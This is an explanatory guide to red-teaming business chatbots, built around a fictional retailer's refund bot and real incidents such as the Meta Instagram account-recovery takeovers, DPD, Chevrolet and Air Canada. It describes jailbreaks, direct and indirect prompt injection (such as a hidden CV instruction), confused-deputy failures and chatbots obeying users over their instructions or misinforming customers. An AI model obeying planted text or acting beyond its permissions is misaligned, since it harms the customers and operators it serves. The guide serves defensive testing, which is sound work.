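# Red-teaming business chatbots: internal and external testers, and what a failed attack shows

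## What is being tested when a business chatbot is red-teamed?

A business chatbot is a conversational assistant that an organisation deploys for its customers or staff, for example to answer questions about deliveries or book a day's leave. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next and writes its replies one prediction at a time. Red-teaming a chatbot means attacking it, with permission, to find its failures before others do. Some organisations use their own employees for this, some hire outsiders, and some do both.

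Companies combine a chatbot's language model with instructions, documents, filters and business software, so a customer never deals with the model alone. The model gets most of the attention, but most of what a thief would want, such as refunds, addresses and order histories, is in the other parts of the system.

A fictional British retailer has a support chatbot on its website. The chatbot answers questions using the shop's help pages, looks up orders, pays refunds of up to 50 pounds and emails customers a transcript of the conversation. It handles 200,000 conversations a month. These figures are also fictional, but the design is not unusual.

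### The layers of the chatbot

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she would like her money back.

The language model does the reading and writing. A model supplier, not the retailer, trained it, taught it to refuse certain requests, and also rents it to many other companies.

The model has no information about this shop, so software places a page of written instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation. It instructs the model to be polite, to keep to the shop's business and to promise no refund above 50 pounds. The system prompt is in plain English and reaches the model in the same stream of text as the customer's complaint.

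Retrieved documents come next. The software searches the help pages for passages about damaged goods and pastes the best matches into the same stream, so that the model can answer from the shop's actual policy. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Guardrails are filters or rules outside the model that block certain inputs, outputs or actions. One of the retailer's guardrails blocks any outgoing message that appears to contain a payment card number.

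Red-teaming also tests the chatbot's tools. A language model only produces text, so it can't issue a refund itself. When its output contains a refund request in a set format, an ordinary program reads the request and pays, so an error in the text can cause a wrong payment. Order lookup and email work the same way.

Identity checks, such as a login or an order number and postcode, determine whose order the chatbot may open. The chatbot runs on top of ordinary software (the website, the order database, the payment system, the logs), much of which is older than the chatbot and has its own faults.

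How well a rule holds depends heavily on which layer enforces it. If the 50-pound cap exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, a persistent customer may find wording that gets the model to ignore it. If a programmer has written the cap into the refund service, no wording will produce a refund of 60 pounds, although ten refunds of 50 might still go through unless the service also limits repeat refunds.

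One company rarely controls all of this. As Microsoft tells its own cloud customers, responsibility for security generally lies with whoever performs the task. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, goes into more detail. It assigns each kind of text that reaches the model to a responsible party, and the answer depends on how the company came by its chatbot. ("Chatbot vendor" here stands for CoSAI's "AI app developer".)

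| Text that reaches the model | Company runs everything on rented machines | Company builds on a vendor's platform | Company buys a finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types | Deploying company | Deploying company | Deploying company |
| Written instructions | Deploying company | Deploying company | Chatbot vendor |
| Retrieved documents | Deploying company | Shared | Chatbot vendor |
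| Prompts that call tools | Deploying company | Provider of the agent software | Chatbot vendor |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model supplier | Model supplier | Model supplier |

The "shared" entry departs from CoSAI's principle that every component should have exactly one accountable party. The top row is also odd, because it makes the deploying company accountable for text that anyone with a browser can write. CoSAI also holds the deploying company accountable for identity checks, even where the platform provider performs them.

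CoSAI also works through a case close to the retailer's. An attacker uses prompt injection (text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction) to get past a customer chatbot's guardrails, and personal data leaks from a connected database. The model supplier is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for the isolation that should contain the damage, and the developer for the filters and access controls that should have kept the data out of reach. The deploying company is responsible for classifying the data and deciding which of it the chatbot can see. A retailer that discovers such a leak cannot retrain the model, but it can remove the chatbot's access to the data, which may well be the better fix.

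### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The attack surface of a chatbot is every point where an attacker can put something into the system. The chat box is the obvious one. For the retailer's chatbot, another is the delivery note a customer can add to an order ("leave it with the neighbour"), because the model reads the note whenever somebody asks about that order.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. If the retailer's instructions rule out poetry and a customer gets a limerick about kettles by calling it a product description, that is a jailbreak, even though it harms no one. Jailbreaking takes no programming, and *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that people write jailbreaks in everyday language. This is a large part of their appeal to users who have no access to a model's inner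 workings.

Prompt injection comes in two forms. In direct prompt injection, the user types the offending text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes a user who tells a translation program to ignore its directions and give a taunt as the translation. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in something the model reads. For example, a job candidate with no access to a recruiter's system could hide a line in his CV that tells the model scoring it to approve him for interview.

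The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, a much older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved this by keeping commands and data separate, so that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the instructions, the help page and the complaint about the kettle as one run of text and predicts what follows. Developers can make an attack harder by marking some of the text as data or by training the model to give priority to its instructions. But David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely, and advises designers to limit what the system can do, using safeguards that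 do not depend on the model. On this view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, which for the retailer are order lookup, refunds and email.

Security writers disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has changed how it defines jailbreaking. Its earlier entry, *LLM01*, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, while *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* makes it one form of prompt injection. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from KU Leuven in Belgium, treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that has many other uses. This distinction is the most helpful one for a business chatbot, because a tester who has only tried to make the chatbot swear has not tested whether it can be made to email a customer's order to a stranger.

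### Red-teaming and other kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", which covers nearly any useful test. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) more specifically describes red-teamers as probing a system methodically, as an adversary would. Most other tests don't take this adversarial approach.

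A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that yields a score. It is good for comparing two models, or one model before and after an update, but it cannot try another wording when one fails, as an attacker would. The distinction between benchmarks and red-teaming is less clear in practice because red-teamers save their prompts. Running last year's attacks again unchanged is a benchmark, even if it is sold as red-teaming. One of the best-known collections of such prompts, AdvBench, contains 500 adversarial strings. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who build or reuse these collections. Whether they saw red-teaming as open exploration or as classifying outputs depended on their discipline.

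A penetration test looks for conventional software flaws. On the retailer's site, it might reveal that changing a number in a web address opens another customer's order. The testers might never send the chatbot a message. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) note a second difference, drawn from the computer-security literature. Red-teamers first model an adversary and map vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view, while penetration testers look for vulnerabilities directly.

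Quality testing checks how the chatbot handles ordinary users and ordinary errors, such as whether it gives the right returns period or copes with a misspelling like "ketle". Red-teaming overlaps somewhat with this too. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* describes how the company's red team played regular users as well as malicious ones when it tested the Bing search chatbot, because regular users can also trigger harmful output, which would embarrass Microsoft just as much.

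Microsoft distinguishes between red-teaming the bare language model and red-teaming the whole application. Attacking the model helps the people who train it, while attacking the application can reveal failures unrelated to the model's own safety mechanisms. A good result for the model does not establish the same for the application, because the bare model has no refund tool or delivery notes.

A red-team test covers only one configuration of the chatbot, because any change to the system prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour in ways that nobody can predict without testing again. If the retailer rewrites its instructions in March, February's results may not apply to the new configuration. Testers also have to repeat their attacks, because the same input can produce different outputs, and an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try.

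### Where the word comes from, and why people argue about it

The idea of red-teaming is older than the name. Gillespie and colleagues mention the devil's advocate, an office the Catholic church created in the thirteenth century to question candidates for sainthood. Accounts differ on where the "red" comes from. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues trace it to the Cold War, when the American military had some of its own people play the Soviet Union.

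Computer security adopted the practice in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-teaming for AI, but few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The term then spread very quickly. In August 2023, the White House co-hosted a red-teaming contest with more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON, and that October a presidential order on AI, since rescinded, mentioned red-teaming eight times.

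Participants in the contest typed prompts into eight language models and tried, for instance, to get a wrong answer to a maths problem or a made-up credit card number. CSET objects that security professionals use "red-teaming" to mean an attempt to break into a system as a real attacker would. Prompting alone does not test whether an attacker could steal the model, or data that the model can reach through a plug-in. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) concludes that AI red-teaming should count as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, and that AI red teams should also test the parts of a system that are not AI.

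Majumdar and colleagues also think red-teaming is defined too narrowly, but they say the security profession had already narrowed the idea by making it purely adversarial. They see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should start before anybody builds anything, involve lawyers and managers, and cover whether the problem needs AI at all. Feffer and colleagues compared six publicly reported exercises, surveyed the research literature, and found no consensus on scope, structure or how to judge the outcome. They accept that red-teaming is valuable but argue that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater".

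For a chatbot that is already live and paying refunds, the security camp has the stronger argument. The money moves through the parts that are not AI, and a test that leaves them out can reveal little about theft. Majumdar and colleagues want to ask good questions, but the time to ask whether a chatbot should be able to pay refunds was before the retailer connected it to the payment system. A firm can use the name "red-team exercise" whether it sells the retailer a week of rude prompts or a full attempt on the refund service, the postcode check and the delivery notes.

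## When is misuse trivial, and when is it serious?

Theft through a chatbot can be as easy as a prank, and doesn't always take skill, patience or special software. Getting a chatbot to write a rude poem about its owner takes a minute or two and mildly embarrasses the owner. In the spring of 2026, attackers got into as many as 20,000 Instagram accounts simply by asking a support tool for password links.

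The effort an attack takes, in time, skill and access, needs to be measured separately from the damage it does if it works. Trivial misuse is use of a chatbot outside its purpose where the worst result is a small cost or embarrassment. A serious attack is one that, if it worked, would take money, data, accounts or control, or injure someone, however little effort it needs. The table gives a case for each combination of effort and damage. The two invented cases concern the fictional retailer.

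| | Low damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | A customer gets the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to swear (2024) | Strangers ask Meta's support tool for password links to other people's Instagram accounts (2026) |
| High effort | Invented: a hobbyist spends forty hours getting the retailer's chatbot to reveal its system prompt, and learns the returns policy | Invented: a gang studies the refund service for two months, then draws 400 refunds of 50 pounds through bought accounts |

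Testers can overrate a result like the hobbyist's, because anyone who has spent forty hours on a problem will tend to report the result as important. The attack may well have been clever, but it revealed a returns policy that the retailer already publishes on its website. If the system prompt had contained a database password, the same attack would belong in the right-hand column.

The gang, which makes 20,000 pounds, is probably what most managers picture when they hear the word "attacker". Skill and persistence improve an attacker's chances, but the effort an attack takes also determines how many people will try it. Few people can spend two months on an attack, while thousands can copy one from a short video. A low-effort attack on something valuable is therefore more urgent than a difficult one.

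### Pranks and free computing

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology executive, got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with whatever he said and to describe its replies as legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. The chatbot could discuss sales but had no means of making one, and Bakke did not get the car.

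The following month Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked DPD's chatbot to find a missing parcel, but it couldn't help. He then got it to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. His screenshots drew hundreds of thousands of views within a day. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. Both companies looked silly for a week or so, but neither lost money, data or accounts to the user.

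A less conspicuous kind of misuse is using a support chatbot as a free general assistant. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers"), describes a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a well-known Spanish hacker who is now a vice-president at the internet company Cloudflare. Alonso asked a comics shop's chatbot to write a cat-drawing program in COBOL, an old business programming language. The chatbot refused when he asked directly but complied when he included the request in a question about comics. He told his audience that the trick works fairly often, but not always.

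Having the chatbot produce one cat costs the comics shop almost nothing. Alonso then showed how the same approach could turn the chatbot into a service that other people's software can call automatically, and used it for a biscuit recipe, a short science-fiction story and more programming. The shop pays its model supplier for all of this. He pointed out that such a service might attract criminals looking for an AI tool of their own.

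Whether free use is trivial or serious depends on how much it costs. Suppose each conversation costs the fictional retailer 2 pence in fees to its model supplier. (The figure is invented, and real prices vary a great deal with the model and the length of the conversation.) Its 200,000 conversations a month then cost 4,000 pounds. If one visitor in a hundred wants a biscuit recipe, those 2,000 conversations cost 40 pounds, less than the staff time needed to discuss them. But suppose somebody resells access and sends one request a second, each costing the same 2 pence. That makes 86,400 requests a day, at a cost of 1,728 pounds. Over a 30-day month the cost is 51,840 pounds, which is about thirteen times the legitimate bill and equivalent to paying a maximum refund every 42 minutes.

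Each of those requests might be for a biscuit recipe, so a reviewer who grades the replies one at a time would mark them all as trivial, but the damage comes from their volume. A rule against off-topic questions is a poor defence because it relies on the model to recognise them. A limit on messages per visitor works whatever the topic, and a ceiling on total spending works even if the reseller spreads the requests over many addresses. However, once the reseller has used up the budget, honest customers lose the chatbot too. Alonso complains that companies monitor the questions but not the answers. A retailer that occasionally checked its chatbot's replies would probably question why some contained COBOL.

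### The Instagram account takeovers

Brejlová notes that how far an attacker can go beyond free computing depends on the permissions the operator has granted. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, gave the AI support assistant it launched in March 2026 the important permission to act on requests as well as answer questions. The assistant's listed functions included password resets, and Meta had begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada (Meta, 2026).

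The most detailed first-hand account of what followed is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. It concerns High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted account recovery tool. Users locked out of Instagram can ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should first check that the email address belongs to the account. Because of a bug, it did not do this properly and sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account. The recipient could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

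Attackers needed very little else. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the attacker makes his connection appear to come from the account owner's home area, starts a password reset and asks the assistant to link a new email address. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the message from one such video, a request of a few short sentences.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The flaw may have been known before the breach. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. Krebs on Security reports that word spread through several Telegram channels only on 31 May. Both accounts could be true if a small group kept the method secret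 for some weeks.

The Maine entry lists 20,225 people affected in total, which is an upper bound given how Meta counted. Meta included users who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It told Nebraska that the state's count of 37 was an upper bound because some of these users may have recovered their own accounts. SecurityWeek reports the same caveat for the total.

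Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, give higher figures from internal Meta documents that the New York Times had seen. The attack affected about 34,000 accounts. The attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The other 14,000 may include accounts where the reset worked but two-factor authentication stopped the login, though Isaac and Tan do not break the number down. Engadget reports that attackers could request resets on protected accounts but not take them over, and the hackers behind the video said the same. International Business Times UK's headline, *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators*, conflicts with this, but Meta's letter and the hackers' statement are better evidence.

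Much of the profit was in short Instagram usernames, which collectors buy for thousands of dollars. The hackers claimed that the ones they took could be resold for more than half a million dollars. Others wanted an audience, and posted pro-Iranian images from the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Similar posts appeared on the dormant Obama White House account, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta disputes that the account was taken this way. Anyone who got into an account could also have read its private messages, and Meta does not know what they looked at.

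Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attack, cancelled the outstanding links and made the owners of affected accounts prove who they were. On Monday 1 June its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the problem was fixed. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Some of those members were selling stolen usernames, so their claims are weak evidence, but the users' reports are harder to dismiss.

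### Was it prompt injection?

International Business Times UK cites independent researchers who call the attack a textbook case of prompt injection. Arthur, a company that sells AI monitoring software, attributes a similar view to Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security firm Sophos. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term in 2022, disagrees. He wrote that the attack "hardly even qualifies as a prompt infection" (apparently a slip for "injection") and that nobody should let a support bot hand over an account in one step (Willison, 2026).

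Meta denies that the AI was at fault. According to its letter, the tool "functioned as intended" and the bug was in a separate part of the code. Stone likewise blamed "internal back-end checks".

Prompt injection requires a mistake by the model. According to Meta, the model did its job by passing on a request for a reset link, and the software behind it then failed to compare two email addresses. If so, Willison is right that "prompt injection" is a poor label for the attack. The label would fit better if Meta had relied on the model to decide who owned an account, because the attackers would then have tricked the model into a wrong decision. Some press reports suggest this happened, but the journalists were working from videos and could not inspect the code.

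Meta's account is also too favorable to Meta. "The tool worked" is true only if "the tool" means just the part that handled the conversation. The system as a whole sent strangers what they needed to get into other people's accounts. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, in a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, called it an architecture failure, because the model could take privileged actions without matching access controls. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* instead uses a term from the 1980s, "confused deputy", which means a program with authority that is led to act for someone without it. This seems the best description, because it holds no matter exactly where the fault lay.

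The label matters because it suggests a repair. Someone who diagnoses prompt injection will retrain the model or filter what users type, but neither would have stopped a polite request of exactly the kind the tool was built to handle. The fix for a missing check is ordinary code that compares the address given with the address on file. Meta has promised to fix that check before it relaunches the tool.

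It is not known whether anyone red-teamed the tool before its release. Meta promises rigorous testing in its launch post, but in a passage about systems that find scams and illegal content, so the promise is not evidence about account recovery. Meta does not discuss earlier testing in its letter to Nebraska. Isaac and Tan quote a message that an employee wrote after the attack, "Security testing is a continuous process", but it does not show whether the tool was red-teamed before release.

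Human support agents can also be talked into skipping an identity check, as Ian Goldin, a researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security, and thieves were stealing usernames long before 2026. The Next Web may still be right that a human agent would have checked the caller's identity in this case. Automation also has benefits, and Meta credits its automated support with a 30 percent rise last year in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts.

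The argument for worrying more about chatbots than about gullible staff depends on what companies are now connecting to chatbots. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) points out that the Instagram tool could only reset passwords, which limited the damage. In the same week it disabled that tool, Meta launched a Business Agent that closes sales and takes payments for other firms. A similar missing check in that agent would directly cost somebody money.

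### Harm without an attacker

A chatbot can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

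In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and held that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website over another. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

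The sum is small, but the case is worth comparing with the one-dollar Tahoe. Bakke's conversation looks far worse in a screenshot, but he would have had a weaker claim in court than Moffatt, because he had told the chatbot what to reply and could hardly say it had misled him. Moffatt asked an honest question, and his conversation looks normal. A reviewer skimming the logs for rude words or strange requests would miss it, and every other customer who asked the same question might have received the same answer. Finding failures like this takes testers who ask ordinary questions and know the company's policies well enough to notice a wrong answer.

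### A severity scale

When a company decides which findings to fix first, ranking them by four questions is more defensible than ranking them by how shocking they are: How bad is the consequence? How many people does it reach? Can the company put it right? What does the attacker get that he couldn't have found with a web search?

| Level | Consequence | Reach | Can the company put it right? | Attacker's gain beyond a web search |
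|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Embarrassment, or pennies of computing | The person typing | There is nothing to put right | None, or a funny screenshot |
| Minor | A small loss with a clear limit | A few people | Yes, with an apology or a payment | Some free computing |
| Serious | An attacker takes money, data or an account, or losses become substantial | A few people or one company | Mostly, with some work | Something only this system can give |
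| Critical | Injury, or an attacker in control of the system | Hundreds of people or more | No, or only in part | Something to sell or use again |

The consequence sets the starting level. If the reach and the difficulty of repair both belong in a more severe row of the table, the finding moves down one row. The last question mainly keeps testers from overrating a finding. If the retailer's chatbot explains how to pick a cheap padlock, it has broken its rules, but the finding is trivial because anybody can find the same lesson online in a minute. If the chatbot reveals which customers are away on holiday, it has given out information that people couldn't have found with a search engine.

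The DPD poem is trivial by these rules. Hundreds of thousands of people saw it, but reach counts only people who were harmed, and seeing the poem didn't harm them. The wrong answer Moffatt received is minor because Air Canada could repair it with a payment. If a thousand customers had the same loss, the total would be about 650,000 dollars and the case would be serious. The resold computing is serious at 51,840 pounds a month. It would also be serious if the retailer's chatbot emailed one customer's address to a stranger. The Instagram case starts as serious because attackers took accounts, and becomes critical because it reached thousands of people and Meta could repair it only in part. Jane Wong, a security researcher whose usernames the attackers took, told Reuters that reinstating her account took her 5 to 10 minutes, but Meta cannot undo the exposure of private messages that a stranger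 has already read.

The boundaries between severity levels are a matter of judgement, and the same output can belong on different levels for different companies. Swearing by a parcel firm's chatbot is trivial, but a single cruel sentence from a hospital's chatbot for distressed patients could harm somebody. The hospital should grade that sentence as critical even if it took no effort to elicit.

### Two ways to get it wrong

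One mistake is to treat a screenshot of a rude reply as a breach. Suppose a customer publishes a rude limerick that the retailer's chatbot wrote, and a manager orders a much stricter language filter. If the new filter wrongly blocks even 1 percent of conversations, it turns away 2,000 customers a month, including some who swore while making an ordinary complaint. Programmers also spend time adjusting the filter that they could have spent limiting repeat refunds. A test report can encourage this mistake by counting findings without considering their severity, so that forty rude replies look like a bigger problem than one unauthorised refund.

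Still, a prank can expose a weakness that matters elsewhere. The Chevrolet chatbot dropped its instructions because a visitor asked it to. A visitor could get a chatbot to ignore a refund cap in the same way if the cap exists only in the system prompt. A good tester records the limerick as trivial, then checks what else the same trick can do. If it gives access to the refund tool, the problem is serious, and the tester should report the refund as the main finding and mention the limerick only briefly.

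The opposite mistake is to treat a chatbot's refusal of rude prompts as evidence that it is secure. Suppose a tester sends the retailer's chatbot 500 requests for insults and obscenities, and the chatbot refuses them all. The retailer has learned something about its model and language filter, but not whether the refund service limits repeat refunds, because none of the messages involved that service. The Instagram attackers' message was polite, so a tool that refused every request for offensive language would still have sent the link.

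A model's refusal of 500 provocations is weak evidence that it will keep to the refund rule. The supplier trained it to refuse abusive requests, but nobody has trained it to observe this retailer's 50-pound cap. The same chatbot could refuse every obscenity and still approve a 60-pound refund for a customer who tells a sad enough story.

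## How is a red-team exercise on a deployed chatbot carried out?

A red-team exercise starts by identifying what the organisation could lose, and the testers write their prompts several steps later. For the fictional retailer, they would start with refunds, order histories and addresses, which 500 requests for obscenities would not have tested.

Published guides divide the work into different numbers of steps. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has three: identify the risks, test for them and assess the results. *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a typical exercise in four steps but says there is no single formula. *AI security testing*, from the OWASP AI Exchange, has eight steps, ending with a retest after the fixes.

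The guidance changes quickly, so the versions matter. The IMDA kit is version 1.0, from January 2026. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is also version 1.0, but OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page now also lists a newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described it in July as a draft open for public comment, so the manual's eight phases may still change. IMDA uses "red teaming" only for probing what a chatbot writes, with either hostile or harmless prompts, so a retailer whose chatbot pays refunds also needs the OWASP material, which covers tools and permissions.

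### What must not happen

The retailer first lists its assets: the money the refund service can pay, the order records, the ability to send email in the shop's name, the computing budget and customers' trust in its answers. For each asset, somebody writes down what the chatbot must never do, precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it had happened. "The chatbot must protect customer data" is too vague for that. A usable entry looks like this:

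> Forbidden outcome 2 is that the chatbot gives any detail of an order to a person who has not passed the identity check for that order. Even a surname or a delivery date counts, whether it appears in the chat or in an emailed transcript. The retailer will accept no successful attacks of this kind.

The last line follows IMDA's recommendation to set the pass mark before the test, so that nobody can move it after seeing the results. Later changes need a justification. IMDA also recommends non-negotiable limits, called "hard gates", for severe or irreversible harm.

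A percentage pass mark is poorly suited to testing for theft. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government chatbots, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 percent safe replies. In a test of 900 attempts, that mark would allow 45 failures. If each failure gave away the maximum refund, the chatbot could pass after losing 2,250 pounds. To address this, Litmus requires an investigation after even one failure in a high-stakes category. The retailer could sensibly accept a few rude replies but no unauthorised refunds.

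The next step is the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. The retailer's threat model has four attackers. A bored customer wants a funny screenshot and has ten minutes. A refund fraudster has a dozen bought accounts and a month. A reseller wants free computing and can write software. The fourth is a customer's former partner, who wants to know what she is buying and when she will be at home to receive it. He has no technical skill, but he knows her postcode and may find an order number in an old shared inbox, and the identity check requires only those two things.

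A standard list of risks helps testers catch omissions. OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition of its top ten for language-model applications on 1 September. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide by the software vendor Respan, the first three entries are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its job requires.

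### Entry points and access

The testers then choose where to attack the retailer's chatbot: the chat box, the delivery note, the form that asks for an order number and postcode, or the help pages. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send planted text along the route a real attacker would use. To test the delivery note, a tester orders a kettle and writes the note at checkout, because the shop's software might shorten or filter the text before the model reads it. For a planted document, the tester first confirms that the search finds it. Without this check, an attack may fail only because the model never received the text.

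Testers can check some controls without talking to the chatbot. For example, a tester can send a request for 60 pounds directly to the refund service. If the service pays, that single request shows that it does not enforce the cap. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the controls on tools directly this way.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, in version 1.10 of its red-teaming guide, classifies testing as black-box, grey-box or white-box according to how much the tester knows about the system. A black-box tester has only the chat window. This is realistic for an attacker who is just starting, but the tester may spend two paid days discovering that the chatbot has a refund tool, which the retailer could easily have told him. A grey-box tester has partial knowledge, for example the system prompt and a list of tools. A white-box tester also has the logs and code.

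The logs are valuable because they show near misses. Suppose a tester asks for 60 pounds and the chatbot declines. In the chat window the model seems to have followed its rules, but the log may show that it requested the payment and that only the refund service stopped it from going through. The retailer therefore gives the logs to the people who grade the attempts, and gives all its testers the system prompt and the list of tools.

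### The live chatbot or a copy

The Japan AI Safety Institute also distinguishes between the live system, a staging environment that closely imitates it, and the development environment where programmers build it. Testers can attack a staging copy without triggering real payments. The retailer fills its copy with invented customers and connects it to a test version of the payment system that only records refunds.

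Copies often lack the protections that programmers find inconvenient. The login may admit everyone, the limit on messages per visitor may be off, and the fraud alarms may be disconnected. Testers on such a copy may open an order that the real identity check would have protected. They also can't find out whether anyone at the retailer would notice 400 refunds in one afternoon. A copy can also hide a real fault, which is worse. If the copy has its own working identity check, testing it will not reveal that the live check is broken, which was the kind of fault behind the Instagram takeovers.

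OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. It also tells them to attack through the application rather than prompt the model directly, so that the test includes the filters. The retailer should list any remaining differences from the live system in its report.

A test on the live chatbot avoids these differences but can do damage. A successful attack on the refund tool pays out real money, and one on order lookup may show the tester a real customer's address, which could be a data breach that the retailer has to report. A flood of test messages could use up the computing budget and leave customers without a chatbot.

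The retailer makes 840 attempts on the copy and 60 on the live chatbot, two for each attack idea. The live testers use accounts and orders that the retailer created for the test, so the order they try to open belongs to a colleague. If all 60 live attempts won the maximum refund, the chatbot would pay out 3,000 pounds, but only to accounts the retailer controls.

### Permission and stop rules

Unauthorised access to a computer system is a crime in Britain, so testers need written permission from someone entitled to give it. The permission lists the systems, accounts, dates and methods it covers. cph-sec's *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding*, a practitioner's handbook, warns against setting boundaries as vague as "all systems" and against leaving out a measure of success or signatures from the business or legal side.

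*Legal, Ethics, and Disclosure for AI Security Testing*, an anonymous course page, explains that a company can authorise attacks on its own chatbot but cannot authorise testers to violate its model supplier's terms. An anonymous page is weak authority for what any particular contract allows, so somebody has to read the retailer's contract with the supplier and ask the supplier about anything unclear. Somebody also has to check the cloud host's terms, especially on floods of traffic, because other customers may share the machines.

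Asking also has a practical purpose, because a supplier that notices hundreds of hostile prompts might suspend the account that sent them. If the live chatbot uses the same account, customers lose access to it. The retailer therefore gives the copy its own account and warns the supplier about the 60 attempts on the live chatbot.

Under the stop rules, testers must pause and phone a named person at the retailer if they see a real customer's data, if the chatbot slows down for customers, or if live refunds reach 500 pounds, which would take ten refunds of the maximum amount. They keep only as much real customer data as they need to prove the finding.

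### People, programs or both

If an attempt by hand takes four minutes, 900 attempts take 60 hours. A program can send them overnight. The simplest programs work through a saved list of prompts and vary them with synonyms, encodings or changes of format. Newer tools use a second language model to attack the chatbot. IMDA describes a loop in which the attacking model writes a prompt, scores the chatbot's reply and uses the score to write a better prompt, until the chatbot breaks its rules.

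Prism Eval, a testing company, used a tool of this kind on AskMax, the customer chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport. IMDA reports that the airport and the testers chose six categories of unwanted behaviour, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. A language model scored how misleading or unsafe AskMax's replies were, and the tool adapted its prompts accordingly. The categories cover a wide range of things a chatbot might wrongly say, but testing for them would show the retailer very little about its refund service.

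Automated tools are good at producing variations but have little information about a particular shop. A general tool probably won't try claiming twice for the same kettle, or using the transcript email to send somebody a stranger's words under the retailer's name. OWASP AI Exchange describes adapting attacks to the business as creative work that requires an understanding of the system. A person also has to decide whether a wrong answer about returns would cost a customer money. IMDA wants human experts to check a sample of an automated judge's decisions because such judges make mistakes.

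Testing entirely by hand has different drawbacks. People get tired, fall back on familiar phrases, and rarely repeat an attack word for word after a fix. The retailer therefore combines the two methods. Its testers write the first five variants of each idea, 150 in total, and a program generates the other 750. A tester removes any that make no sense and has the program replace them.
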